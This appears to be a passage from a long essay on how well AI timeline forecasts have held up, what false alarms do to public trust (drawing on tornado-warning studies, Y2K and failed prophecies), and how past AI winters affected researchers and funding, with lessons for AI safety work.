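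Other checks found smaller errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%; the actual result was 40.7%. Respondents were fairly close on computer use and software engineering but underestimated progress on a hacking test by 20 percentage points. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded an older expert survey on 32 milestones and judged the forecasts about right overall. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, found that users of the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress. Forecasters seem to have done reasonably well when progress was steady but underestimated it when it sped up.

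Forecasts that underestimated progress on benchmarks also did not necessarily underestimate progress toward AGI, since a model can score 94% on a benchmark without much changing outside the AI companies. His scoring is strong evidence against the view that enthusiasts always exaggerate, but weaker evidence that AGI will arrive by any particular date.

### Researchers and company leaders

Jessica Taylor's review of predictions about 2025 found that most had overestimated AI, which appears to contradict Todd. But the two used different samples. Taylor collected notable statements, which tend to come from people with something dramatic to predict, while Todd used a panel, whose members answer the same questions whether or not they expect much to happen.

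Company leaders made many of the boldest claims. In 2024 Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and in 2025 he predicted superintelligence that year or the next "for sure". In March 2025 Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Mowshowitz estimated the share that September at about 40%, with less of it going into finished products. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard of the most prominent predictions, had settled five by August and marked four of them as missed, including these claims by Musk and Amodei. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* attributes six of its 44 statements to Musk, three to the safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and two each to Amodei, Simon and Minsky, but it lists only misses, so it doesn't show how often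 any of them was right.

Safety researchers have often been more cautious in their predictions than AI companies. Anthropic predicted that AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, gave this about a 6% chance.

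Others in the field have made predictions that failed or may soon fail. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, warned that AI capable of causing hundreds of deaths or billions of dollars in damage would probably arrive in 2025, and Taylor found no strong sign that it had. Leopold Aschenbrenner, also formerly at OpenAI, predicted AGI by 2027 in his widely read 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. A 2026 scorecard of the essay marks three of its main predictions as on track, one (that downloadable models would fade) as clearly wrong, and four as undecided.

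The public rarely distinguishes between these groups. When AGI doesn't arrive by a date Musk predicted, people who never agreed with him share the blame, including some at organisations that depend on officials' trust.

### What the 2025 episode cost

Transformer predicted that policymakers would lose their sense of urgency after GPT-5, and that the worst result might be false confidence among people like Sacks. Fortune (2026) reported that in January Sacks was still equating calls for more safety measures with giving up the race for AI.

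It is harder to find a decision that GPT-5's launch changed. The Trump administration had favoured deregulation since taking office in January 2025. In the week after the launch, Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, but Nvidia had already announced in July that the government would allow its sales to resume. Less than eight weeks after the launch, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The law might have been stronger if people had been more worried about AI that year, but the episode did not stop it.

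Investors and funders did not withdraw money on any visible scale either. AI shares did not fall when GPT-5 disappointed people, and no large safety funder announced that it was withdrawing. 80,000 Hours softened its wording but kept its strategy. The clearest damage was to the field's reputation, because officials and newspapers told a large audience that the field had been wrong, and the later corrections probably reached far fewer people.

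The doubts had about six months to spread before the release of better coding agents countered them. In a real stall, forecasters would have no new model to point to, and the doubts might last for years. The forecasts criticized in 2025 were also for dates that had not yet arrived. A failed prediction would therefore do at least as much damage as this episode did, but the episode is little guide to how much more it could do.

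### What would count as a miss

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published predictions of when AI would become an "automated coder", meaning that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
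| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

If no such AI exists at the end of 2028, the outcome will be the one Lifland thought more likely than not, and Halstead will have been wrong on a forecast he gave close to even odds. Kokotajlo will be somewhat wrong, and clearly wrong if there is still no such AI by May 2030. The group's November forecast is easier to prove wrong, because it expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

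Two years without AGI should change people's minds. Suppose a funder gives 80% weight to the AI Futures Project's view and 20% to the expert panel's. Suppose also that the first view implies a 50% chance of AGI before 2028 and 75% before 2029, while the second implies 3% and 5%. If 2027 passes without AGI, the weight on the first view should fall to 67%, and if 2028 does too, to 51%. That is a large change, but the funder would still have good reason to keep preparing for an early arrival.

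Some predictions are much easier to refute. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said it was "near guaranteed" that models would be capable of automating any white-collar job by 2027 or 2028, which will be false if they still can't at the end of 2028. Musk's deadline is the end of this month. Anthropic's is early 2027, though people will argue about whether models that prove famous theorems already meet part of its definition.

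A deliberate slowdown would make it unfair to judge forecasts by their dates. Since August, Lifland and colleagues have stated that their dates apply only if development goes as fast as the technology allows, so a pause in 2027 would leave their forecast untested. Publishing this condition beforehand makes it more convincing, though critics would probably still call it an excuse. Other forecasters could also publish such conditions in advance. The *Situational Awareness* scorecard already lists the evidence that would reverse each of its verdicts.

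The record supports working as if AGI will arrive soon, because most forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. It also supports Ord's advice to plan for a wide range of dates and be careful about naming a year.

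## What false alarms do to trust

Avoiding dates and waiting for better evidence also risks giving a warning too late to be useful. Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, thinks people are too afraid of "crying wolf". The boy in the fable lied, but people now use the phrase for anyone who was openly alarmed about something that turned out fine. She argues that if a wolf attack does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack.

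### When a warning is worth its cost

Weather forecasters use a similar calculation, the cost-loss rule. Let C be the cost of responding to a warning, L the loss if the danger comes and nobody has responded, and p the probability that it comes. Responding costs C, while doing nothing costs pL on average, so a warning is worthwhile if

p > C / L

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) calculates when the boy in the fable should raise the alarm. Each response costs $60, because six villagers lose an hour's work at $10 each, and the three sheep at risk are worth $200 each, or $600. The boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to nine in ten of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

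The rule leaves out how a false alarm affects the next warning. If a share r of listeners remains after each false alarm, n false alarms cause a total loss of 1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹, and the real alarm that follows prevents a loss of 99rⁿ. When nobody stops listening, Grace's limit is 99 false alarms. If each one drives away 5% of the remaining listeners, the limit falls to 34, and if each drives away 20%, it falls to 13.

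The missing term can also change the decision about a single warning. Suppose that a safety group sees a 5% chance of a disaster a hundred times as costly as responding to it, and expects to face a second danger of the same size later, with a probability of 50%. The group should warn now if

pL − C > (1 − p) × d × B

Here d is the drop in the share of people who would respond to the second warning, and B is the value of a full response to it. With C = 1 and L = 100, the first warning gains 4 and B is 49. If a false alarm lowers the later response by five percentage points, the expected loss is 2.3, which is less than the gain, so the group should issue the first warning. At ten points, the expected loss rises to 4.7 and the group should keep quiet. Nobody has measured d for warnings about AI.

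Roulston and Smith had no measurements of the public's intolerance of false alarms for weather either, so they tried a range of assumptions. When responding cost 1% of the possible loss and the public was only mildly intolerant, the best probability threshold for a warning rose from 1% to about 30%. Using the higher threshold cut average costs by more than half. But raising the threshold saved less than 5% when the public was very intolerant and confident forecasts were rare, because people responded only to warnings that were nearly certain.

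AI safety researchers may gain little by staying silent to protect their credibility, because they are unlikely to be nearly certain of an AI catastrophe while there is still time to prevent it.

### Evidence from tornado warnings

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios. Other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29% and injuries by 14 to 32%. Warning time had an effect of about the same size. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by catching more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms.

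Their data covered deaths and injuries but not whether people had taken shelter. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) surveyed people within a month of severe weather about what they had done. It found a cry-wolf effect, which most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had not. Each increase of ten percentage points in a county's false-alarm ratio was associated with about 18% lower odds that a resident had taken some protective action.

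The result is odd, because residents didn't know how often the warnings were wrong. Nearly 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of warnings in most areas were false. Their impressions did not predict what they did. Trainor and colleagues advised caution and said part of the causal explanation was missing.

A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people across twelve southeastern states. Residents guessed that 39% of local warnings were false, but the true average was about 87%. Neither the actual share of false warnings nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action. After a false alarm, people mostly felt relief and gratitude, and 58% said they would be more likely to follow the next warning, though 38% said they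 would second-guess it. An effect would have been hard to detect, however, because nearly all the counties surveyed had a very high share of false warnings.

Other evidence suggests that repeated false alarms matter more than a single one. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing for University College London's Warning Research Centre, concludes that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the last one was false. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people below a dam in Washington State. In July 2020 a siren and a recorded voice announced that the dam had failed, and residents jammed the roads trying to escape. Seven more false alarms followed in four years, and each time nobody came to the evacuation site where the mayor was waiting.

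Failing to predict disasters damages trust too, but it makes people more cautious. Nautilus also reports an online experiment in which participants used ten seasonal weather forecasts to decide how much to spend on protection. People who often got false alarms spent less than those with more accurate forecasts. People whose forecasts often missed bad seasons spent more, even when the forecast was for a good season, because they no longer believed it.

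These studies put a plausible upper limit on the damage from one honest mistake, but they are an imperfect guide to AI. Sheltering from a tornado takes minutes, whereas restricting an industry can cost billions. People in tornado country have also seen some warnings come true. And some AI companies and officials have good reason to publicise every missed AGI date, while no industry profits from persuading the public that tornado warnings are worthless.

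### Whether it helps to admit uncertainty

Giving a probability seems to protect trust better than small improvements in accuracy do. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. A computer advised them, and the researchers varied how often it raised a false alarm. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often participants followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing led them to follow it more often and make better decisions.

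In *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (2022), Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues gave 489 students forecasts for 40 storms, with seven updates for each. Students lost points for sheltering, about 300 at first, and lost 1,500 if a tornado caught them unprotected. Those who saw percentages understood the risk best, made the best decisions and trusted the forecasts most. Trust was lowest among students who saw colour codes, and they often took the colours to show how severe a storm would be instead of how likely it was. Most of the students had never experienced a tornado, and they could lose only points.

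The benefit may not extend to every kind of uncertainty. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, that tested how people respond to uncertainty about facts such as unemployment figures. Admitting uncertainty lowered trust slightly, mainly when the researchers expressed it in words rather than as a numerical range.

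A safety researcher who says "a 25% chance by the end of 2028" probably loses little trust by sounding unsure, but people may remember only the date. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers find no wolf and call the boy an alarmist, although he had put the chance at one in twenty.

### What happens to a group when its prediction fails

Critics sometimes compare people who predict imminent AGI with doomsday cults, and expect them to believe even more strongly once the predicted date has passed. The idea comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who said aliens had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the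 book, the group avoided publicity until the flood failed to arrive, then announced that its goodness had saved the world and began seeking converts. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts.

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly opened archives to argue that the book's central claims are false and that the psychologists who wrote it knew this. Martin's followers had issued press releases, published her messages in magazines and recruited visitors for months before the predicted date. Afterwards Martin recanted and the group dissolved.

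The researchers also influenced the group they were supposed to observe. Its members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry", and Kelly says Riecken invented psychic messages. On the night of the failure, Riecken mocked Martin's attempt to explain the failure, then returned and declared that his doubts were gone. She produced the message about the group's goodness only after that. The group's new eagerness to share that message with the press became the book's main evidence.

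Later studies had already given reasons for doubt. After its predicted apocalypse failed to happen, a Pentecostal group did not start recruiting, and a Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions reduced their recruiting. Kelly adds that scholars who say most groups survive have relied too heavily on groups that lasted long enough to be studied. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that some scholars accept the ethical criticisms but do not think Kelly's case overturns all the work based on the book. Psychologists have also tested cognitive dissonance in many laboratory experiments, so the theory does not depend on this one group.

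The archival work matters to AI safety because the field has drawn on the same book. A LessWrong post, also called *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky cited the book in an essay on "evaporative cooling", in which moderate members leave a group after a failure and the rest become more extreme. If Kelly is right, the field should worry less about becoming more fervent after a missed date and more about losing people. Someone who left another career because AGI seemed two years away may return to it in year four. However, forecasters who publish probabilities differ from prophets because their supporters can expect some dates to pass without the predicted event.

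### The millennium bug and the famine that did not come

A predicted disaster may fail to happen because people prevented it. Many twentieth-century computers stored years as two digits, so in 2000 they might have read the year as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January. Many people decided that the "Y2K" problem had been a hoax. Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Italy had spent much less and had no disaster either.

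The Y2K danger was real, though probably smaller than the loudest warnings suggested. Programmers could set a computer's clock forward and watch it fail, and one system they missed gave more than 150 pregnant women in England wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. These failures are the best evidence against the claim that Y2K was a hoax. If safety work prevents an AI disaster, people defending that work will need similar evidence, such as a test record showing that a model completed an attack before its developers added safeguards.

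The biologist Paul Ehrlich's warning is much harder to defend. His 1968 book *The Population Bomb* said that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people will starve to death". Famines killed a few million people then. World population has more than doubled since the book appeared, and food production has grown faster, in large part because of high-yield wheat and rice. Ehrlich could not claim that his warning had prevented the deaths, because he had written that they would come despite any emergency programmes.

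His career and the environmental movement both survived the error. In 1990 he won a MacArthur fellowship and the Crafoord Prize, and lost a bet with the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five metals would rise. The United States adopted many of its main environmental laws in the decade for which he had predicted famine. But opponents of environmental policy have quoted his prediction for half a century, often against scientists who never agreed with it.

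Fear of overpopulation also did direct harm. India sterilised about six million men in 1976, many under pressure, while foreign governments and lenders urged it to slow population growth. Ehrlich was only one of many people raising the alarm, but the episode is a problem for Grace's calculation, which treats the harm from a false alarm as small and known. The harm can be far larger if governments respond with coercion.

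### How to word a warning

In Forethought's essay on broad timelines, Ord says that when experts name a year, most people think they can start complaining then if the event hasn't happened. He expects such complaints in 2027, because so many news outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a precise prediction. Kokotajlo's median was four years away when Ord wrote, but Ord thinks listeners would hear "four years" as "between three and five". He prefers the summary a shrewd official might give after seeing the whole forecast, which is that the event could be next year or six presidential terms away, with a one in five chance that it falls outside that range.

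A range that wide can sound like an excuse for doing nothing, and it is nearly impossible to prove wrong. Forecasters can avoid both problems by adding probabilities for a few near dates, as the AI Futures Project does. The outcome of one 25% forecast is little evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, but about ten out of forty such forecasts should come true. Grace also wants people to judge warnings by such track records instead of denouncing anyone who warned of something that did not happen.

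*Socio-meteorology* (2021) models public trust in flood warnings as depending on the forecaster's recent successes and failures, so a correct warning can repair the damage from a false one. Safety researchers who warn of AI catastrophe cannot wait for one to restore their reputation. They need successes on smaller questions, such as when AI will be able to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, and they need to publish their failures too. When they change a forecast, they should put the old figure beside the new one and explain the difference, because newspapers will do so if they don't.

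Some warnings should be conditional. The truth of "If companies let AI run its own research without outside checks, we could lose control of it" doesn't depend on whether AI can do such research in 2027 or 2040. Forecasters should state the condition beforehand and say what would show that it had been met. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* suggests presenting volcano alerts as signs of raised risk, because the public loses patience fastest when it hears them as yes-or-no predictions. When a volcano on Guadeloupe threatened to erupt in 1976, officials evacuated the area. No major eruption followed, but later reviewers judged the decision justified. Asteroid researchers use the Torino Scale to announce impact risks, and climate scientists attach fixed meanings to words such as "likely".

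Arguments that don't depend on a date are the least likely to become false alarms. People who warn of nuclear war have kept much of their audience for decades even though no such war has happened, perhaps partly because they seldom say when it will. A law that requires safeguards once a model can help make a biological weapon doesn't depend on a date either. Its supporters have to show that the law's test measures the right ability, but they don't have to predict when a model will pass it.

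The field can't use such arguments to decide when to change its own plans. One writer on LessWrong has proposed that people worried about AI agree now to stop and reconsider their strategy if nothing has happened by 2028. The writer thinks that strategy has relied on fear for two decades. A reader replied that if forecasters expected self-driving cars in 2027 and then, in 2028, expected them in 2030, few people would bet their savings against the new date.

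One missed date would be a reason to review the forecasts, though the reader is right that it would not refute them. The funder in the earlier example, who began 80% confident in the AI Futures Project's view, would be 51% confident after two years without AGI. That would justify moving some money to slower projects while keeping much of the work on early arrival. The review would be more credible if the field defined "nothing has happened" beforehand and invited some outsiders to take part.

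The evidence on false alarms supports using a wide range of dates, as Ord does, and adopting the resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor propose. People who work as if transformative AI will arrive soon can keep their priorities if they stop staking their credibility on a single year.

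## What past AI winters did to researchers and funding

AI researchers have twice lost much of their funding after promising more than they could deliver, although historians disagree about how widespread the first loss was. Both times, a few government agencies had been paying for most of the work. Some researchers carried on for years with very little money, and a small group of them developed the methods behind today's AI.

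### The end of American machine translation

By 1964 the US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded research on translating foreign languages by computer for about a decade. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) said an agency might fund such research either because it was interesting science of broad relevance to the agency or because it promised to save money or meet a practical need soon. The committee decided that the agencies had mostly funded the research for its practical results, and judged it by that standard.

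By that standard, machine translation would have been hard to justify even if it had worked. The US Employment Service had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests in Washington for a full-time translator. Scientists could learn to read Russian papers in their own field in 200 hours or less. Computers still could not translate general scientific text without human help, and the committee saw no immediate prospect that they would.

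Some people at the Academy feared that officials would take the report as a reason to stop funding all computational linguistics, the wider study of language by computer. Pierce therefore proposed that the National Science Foundation spend $2.5 million to $3 million a year on that research, separately from any work on practical applications. But Hutchins (1996) notes that most funded research on language processing was then about full-scale translation, so cutting translation funding affected most of the field. When Nelson (1967) described the report in the journal *Science*, only a few American institutions still had machine translation projects, among them the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA.

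### Lighthill's report and the British cuts

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and researchers at Edinburgh were pressing for an American computer. The council's chairman asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for an independent view. Lighthill spent two months on it. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found in the archives that his expenses came to £491.40 for 39 days' work.

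In the survey that opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), Lighthill found respectable though disappointing progress in industrial automation and computer models of the brain. He was much harsher about robots and general problem-solving programs, which researchers hoped would connect automation with the study of the brain. He doubted that AI was a single field without that connection.

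Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that considers ten options at each step has to examine 100,000 sequences to look five steps ahead, and ten billion to look ten steps ahead. Faster computers helped very little, and programs succeeded only when people had built in detailed knowledge of one kind of problem. Lighthill also said that respected scientists had written to him that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000, and he suggested comparing such predictions with the outcomes of earlier ones.

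AI pioneer John McCarthy complained in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited no specific papers. Lighthill's report was also less independent than it looked. Agar shows that the council gave him preliminary guidance, and historian of computing Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh.

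According to an archivist's note on the Lighthill report, Britain's academic establishment, including the council, lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. The next attempt at a large programme came in September 1982. That year Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish by sidelining Michie. But two other advisers had just recommended a significant upgrade to Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that the department was short of both.

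### How far the first winter spread

American AI researchers depended even more heavily on one funder. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, supplied most of the country's AI money from the 1960s. An ARPA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. IBM had supported some of the earliest AI research but lost interest by about 1960.

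Haigh writes that Congress barred ARPA in 1973 from funding research not directly related to military needs, because members feared the military had too much power over universities. The agency added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA, and attached more conditions to its grants. Technology's Stories reports that the agency's managers had already begun cutting AI funding at the start of the 1970s, because the thinking machines that researchers had promised had not appeared.

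Haigh argues that these cuts never amounted to a general winter. The main American association for AI researchers, a special interest group within the Association for Computing Machinery, had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973 and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Its membership grew about 23% a year during what people usually call the worst part of the first winter. Staff at the large laboratories that lost money later wrote the memoirs and gave the speeches, so people came to see their experience as typical of the whole field.

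Membership figures measure interest in AI and are weak evidence about funding, so the association could have grown while MIT and Stanford lost grants. Britain probably had a winter in the 1970s, while the United States had a funding squeeze at a few famous laboratories. Galanos (2023), in *To have done with AI and Internet summer*, wants historians to stop dividing AI's past into winters and summers.

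### The expert systems boom

Funding returned in the early 1980s because of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as a set of rules. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" would interview a specialist such as a doctor, write rules, run them on test cases and ask the specialist about any mistakes. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who led this work, said a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional.

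Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes XCON, the most famous commercial expert system. The computer maker DEC used it to turn each customer's requirements into a list of parts to assemble. XCON began with 480 rules, and DEC said that it and a related system saved the company more than $40 million a year. One founder recalled that about one new expert system company started each week. Two companies that grew out of MIT sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI.

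Governments spent heavily because they were afraid of Japan. In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, roughly $400 million effort to build computers that could reason logically and understand ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Britain responded with the Alvey programme, and DARPA with Strategic Computing. DARPA spent more than $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, according to War on the Rocks.

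DARPA's leaders disagreed about how much to promise. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, thought research was too uncertain for anyone to commit to particular applications. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, also knew it was uncertain but named applications anyway. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* credits his approach with winning the money. The three projects in that title, including the self-driving vehicle, gave Washington specific results to pay for, so their absence was easy to notice later.

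In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale University described a worst case to the main American AI conference. Within five years, he said, self-driving vehicles might fail, Japan might give up on AI, every start-up might close, and researchers might hurriedly rename their projects because nobody would fund anything connected with the field. He thought this was unlikely, but some people already called the scenario the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

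### The fall after 1987

Much of McDermott's worst case came true, nearly on schedule. By 1987 ordinary workstations could run Lisp well and cost much less than Lisp machines, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. One of the two MIT companies went bankrupt that year, and the other in 1993. The Fifth Generation project produced working computers, but few people wanted them because conventional machines had improved so quickly.

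Expert systems turned out to need specialists to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems and their rules. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total was about $6 million, and XCON was probably still worth having. But a company that saved a tenth as much and needed half as many staff would have gained only $1 million a year, before paying for the software. Specialists were also scarce, which pushed up their wages.

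DARPA's Strategic Computing programme made good progress on speech recognition but abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. Budget cuts and changes of leadership made it harder to keep any plan going. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) lists seven DARPA directors, one of them temporary, during the programme's ten years. They counted at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme (*Computer technology*, a review of their book in Issues in Science and Technology). After about 1990, officials merged what was left into a programme for supercomputers and networks. According to the review, it is misleading to call Strategic Computing a failure, and Gwern, in *ARPA and SCI*, suggests that it was too early for many of its goals.

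Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, between 1995 and 2010. But Haigh found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the field in large numbers. Grants did become harder to get, which left fewer places for doctoral students and young researchers. This winter was not worldwide, since AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

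### How some work survived

Researchers renamed their projects, as McDermott had predicted. In the 1990s, companies still automated decisions with rules but called this "business logic". Neural network researchers preferred "machine learning" or "pattern recognition", partly because "artificial intelligence" had become an embarrassing label.

Speech researchers at IBM survived by working on a problem with a measurable result. Fred Jelinek's group used statistics to estimate which word was likely to come next, although most specialists thought that a computer would have to understand a sentence before it could transcribe it reliably. The group could check its progress by counting wrong words. It trained its system on 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust charges. By 1984 the system could recognise 5,000 words, although a mainframe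 needed all night to process one sentence. IBM was willing to wait because it hoped speech recognition would sell mainframes, and it did not think of the work as AI. By the end of the 1990s, people could buy similar software for a home computer.

Self-driving research also continued after DARPA's vehicle failed, because the agency had funded a second group at Carnegie Mellon. A Carnegie Mellon computer later drove a van for all but 52 of the 2,849 miles from Washington to San Diego, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Washington page about the results of federal funding. Haigh describes several other survivors, which had mixed results.

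| Work | How it continued | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian networks, which update probabilities as evidence arrives | Judea Pearl developed them at a university | A new foundation for AI in the 1990s, and a Turing Award in 2011 |
| Simple robots that react directly to their surroundings | Rodney Brooks and his students founded a company | Millions of robotic vacuum cleaners |
| Artificial life, including programs that copy themselves and mutate | The Santa Fe Institute promoted it | It faded as a separate discipline |
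| Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday knowledge as rules | A private company took it over in 1994 | About 30 million rules, but not the general reasoning its founder wanted |

The last two rows help correct stories about persistence, which are skewed because people remember the unfashionable researchers who turned out to be right and forget most of the others.

### The neural network researchers

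Neural networks had gone out of fashion well before the winter of the late 1980s. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt used US military money to build the Mark I Perceptron, a neural network that learned by adjusting its weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer of weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns. For example, it can't learn to detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. Adding layers would remove this limit, but nobody had a good way to work out which weights to change when a multilayer network made a mistake. A leading 1983 textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences.

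In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential paper on backpropagation, which starts with the error in a neural network's output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much each weight contributed. Two years later DARPA proposed an eight-year, $390 million programme on neural networks, according to *Military Funding*, a web page hosted by Swarthmore College. A DARPA official announced that "The future of machine intelligence is not AI", so neural network researchers briefly benefited from the disappointment with expert systems.

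The enthusiasm faded because backpropagation needed more data and computing power than most people had. It worked best on narrow problems such as recognising handwritten digits. Bell Laboratories began working on digit recognition in the mid-1980s with examples from the US Postal Service, and by 1996 its networks were reading bank cheques. But by the early 2000s, most machine learning researchers preferred other methods that were easier to train and often worked as well.

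Hinton had moved from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he objected to computer scientists' involvement in President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence plan. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which supports long-term basic research, helped fund his work there. In 2004 it agreed to fund a new programme led by Hinton, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. The budget was only a few hundred thousand dollars a year, but this was enough because universities already paid the members' salaries, and the programme mainly had to bring them together and support their research. Members included Yann LeCun of New York University and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, along with neuroscientists and psychologists. They often had trouble publishing their work elsewhere, and the meetings gave them an audience that took it seriously.

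In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues found a way to train neural networks with many layers by first training one layer at a time, which revived interest in what they called deep learning. In 2009 he and two students spent a few months at Microsoft and built a speech recognition system that matched one the company had worked on for more than a decade. In 2012 Hinton and two other students entered AlexNet in a competition to identify objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the next best entry. Large investments soon followed, and Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award.

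CIFAR deserves only part of the credit. Backpropagation was much older than the programme, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland made important advances without it. AlexNet also depended on a huge collection of labelled photographs and on cheap graphics chips designed for video games. The programme contributed by keeping a community together until the data and chips existed. Hinton was 38 when he published the backpropagation paper and 64 by the time AlexNet won.

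### Whether another winter is likely

In *The Prospect of an AI Winter* (2023), Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, defined a winter as a fall of at least 50% in annual global AI investment and gave a 5% chance of one by 2030. In his view, past winters happened mainly because AI did not produce impressive results. He thought most investors in 2023 wanted ordinary products, so they might keep investing even if transformative AI took decades. Self-driving cars had disappointed people for years, yet companies developing them still raised more than $12 billion in 2021, above the average for the previous decade.

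The estimate is more than three years old, and Grunewald's definition works less well after such rapid growth. TrendForce forecasts that large cloud companies will more than triple their capital spending between 2025 and 2027. If they then cut it by half, they would still spend about 60% more than in 2025. This might count as a winter by his definition, but few AI researchers would be short of money.

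AI companies also have an income that earlier researchers lacked. Strategic Computing cost $1 billion over ten years. At their current rate of sales, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in that much in about three days, or the inflation-adjusted equivalent in about eight. A single critical report could not end an industry with so many paying customers, although a market crash or a war could still badly damage it.

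### How the lessons apply to safety research

AI safety has few customers of its own, and in this respect it looks more like AI in 1973. Haigh writes that early AI researchers were so vulnerable to changes in government funding because a handful of laboratories did most of the work, they needed expensive computers, and they had little to sell. The same is true of much safety research today.

Safety research could shrink more than AI does. If donors who own AI shares lost half their wealth, and also halved the proportion they give to safety because the danger seemed remote, their donations would fall by 75%. Grunewald expected an AI winter to leave him "pretty much" out of a job, because there would be little AI left to govern.

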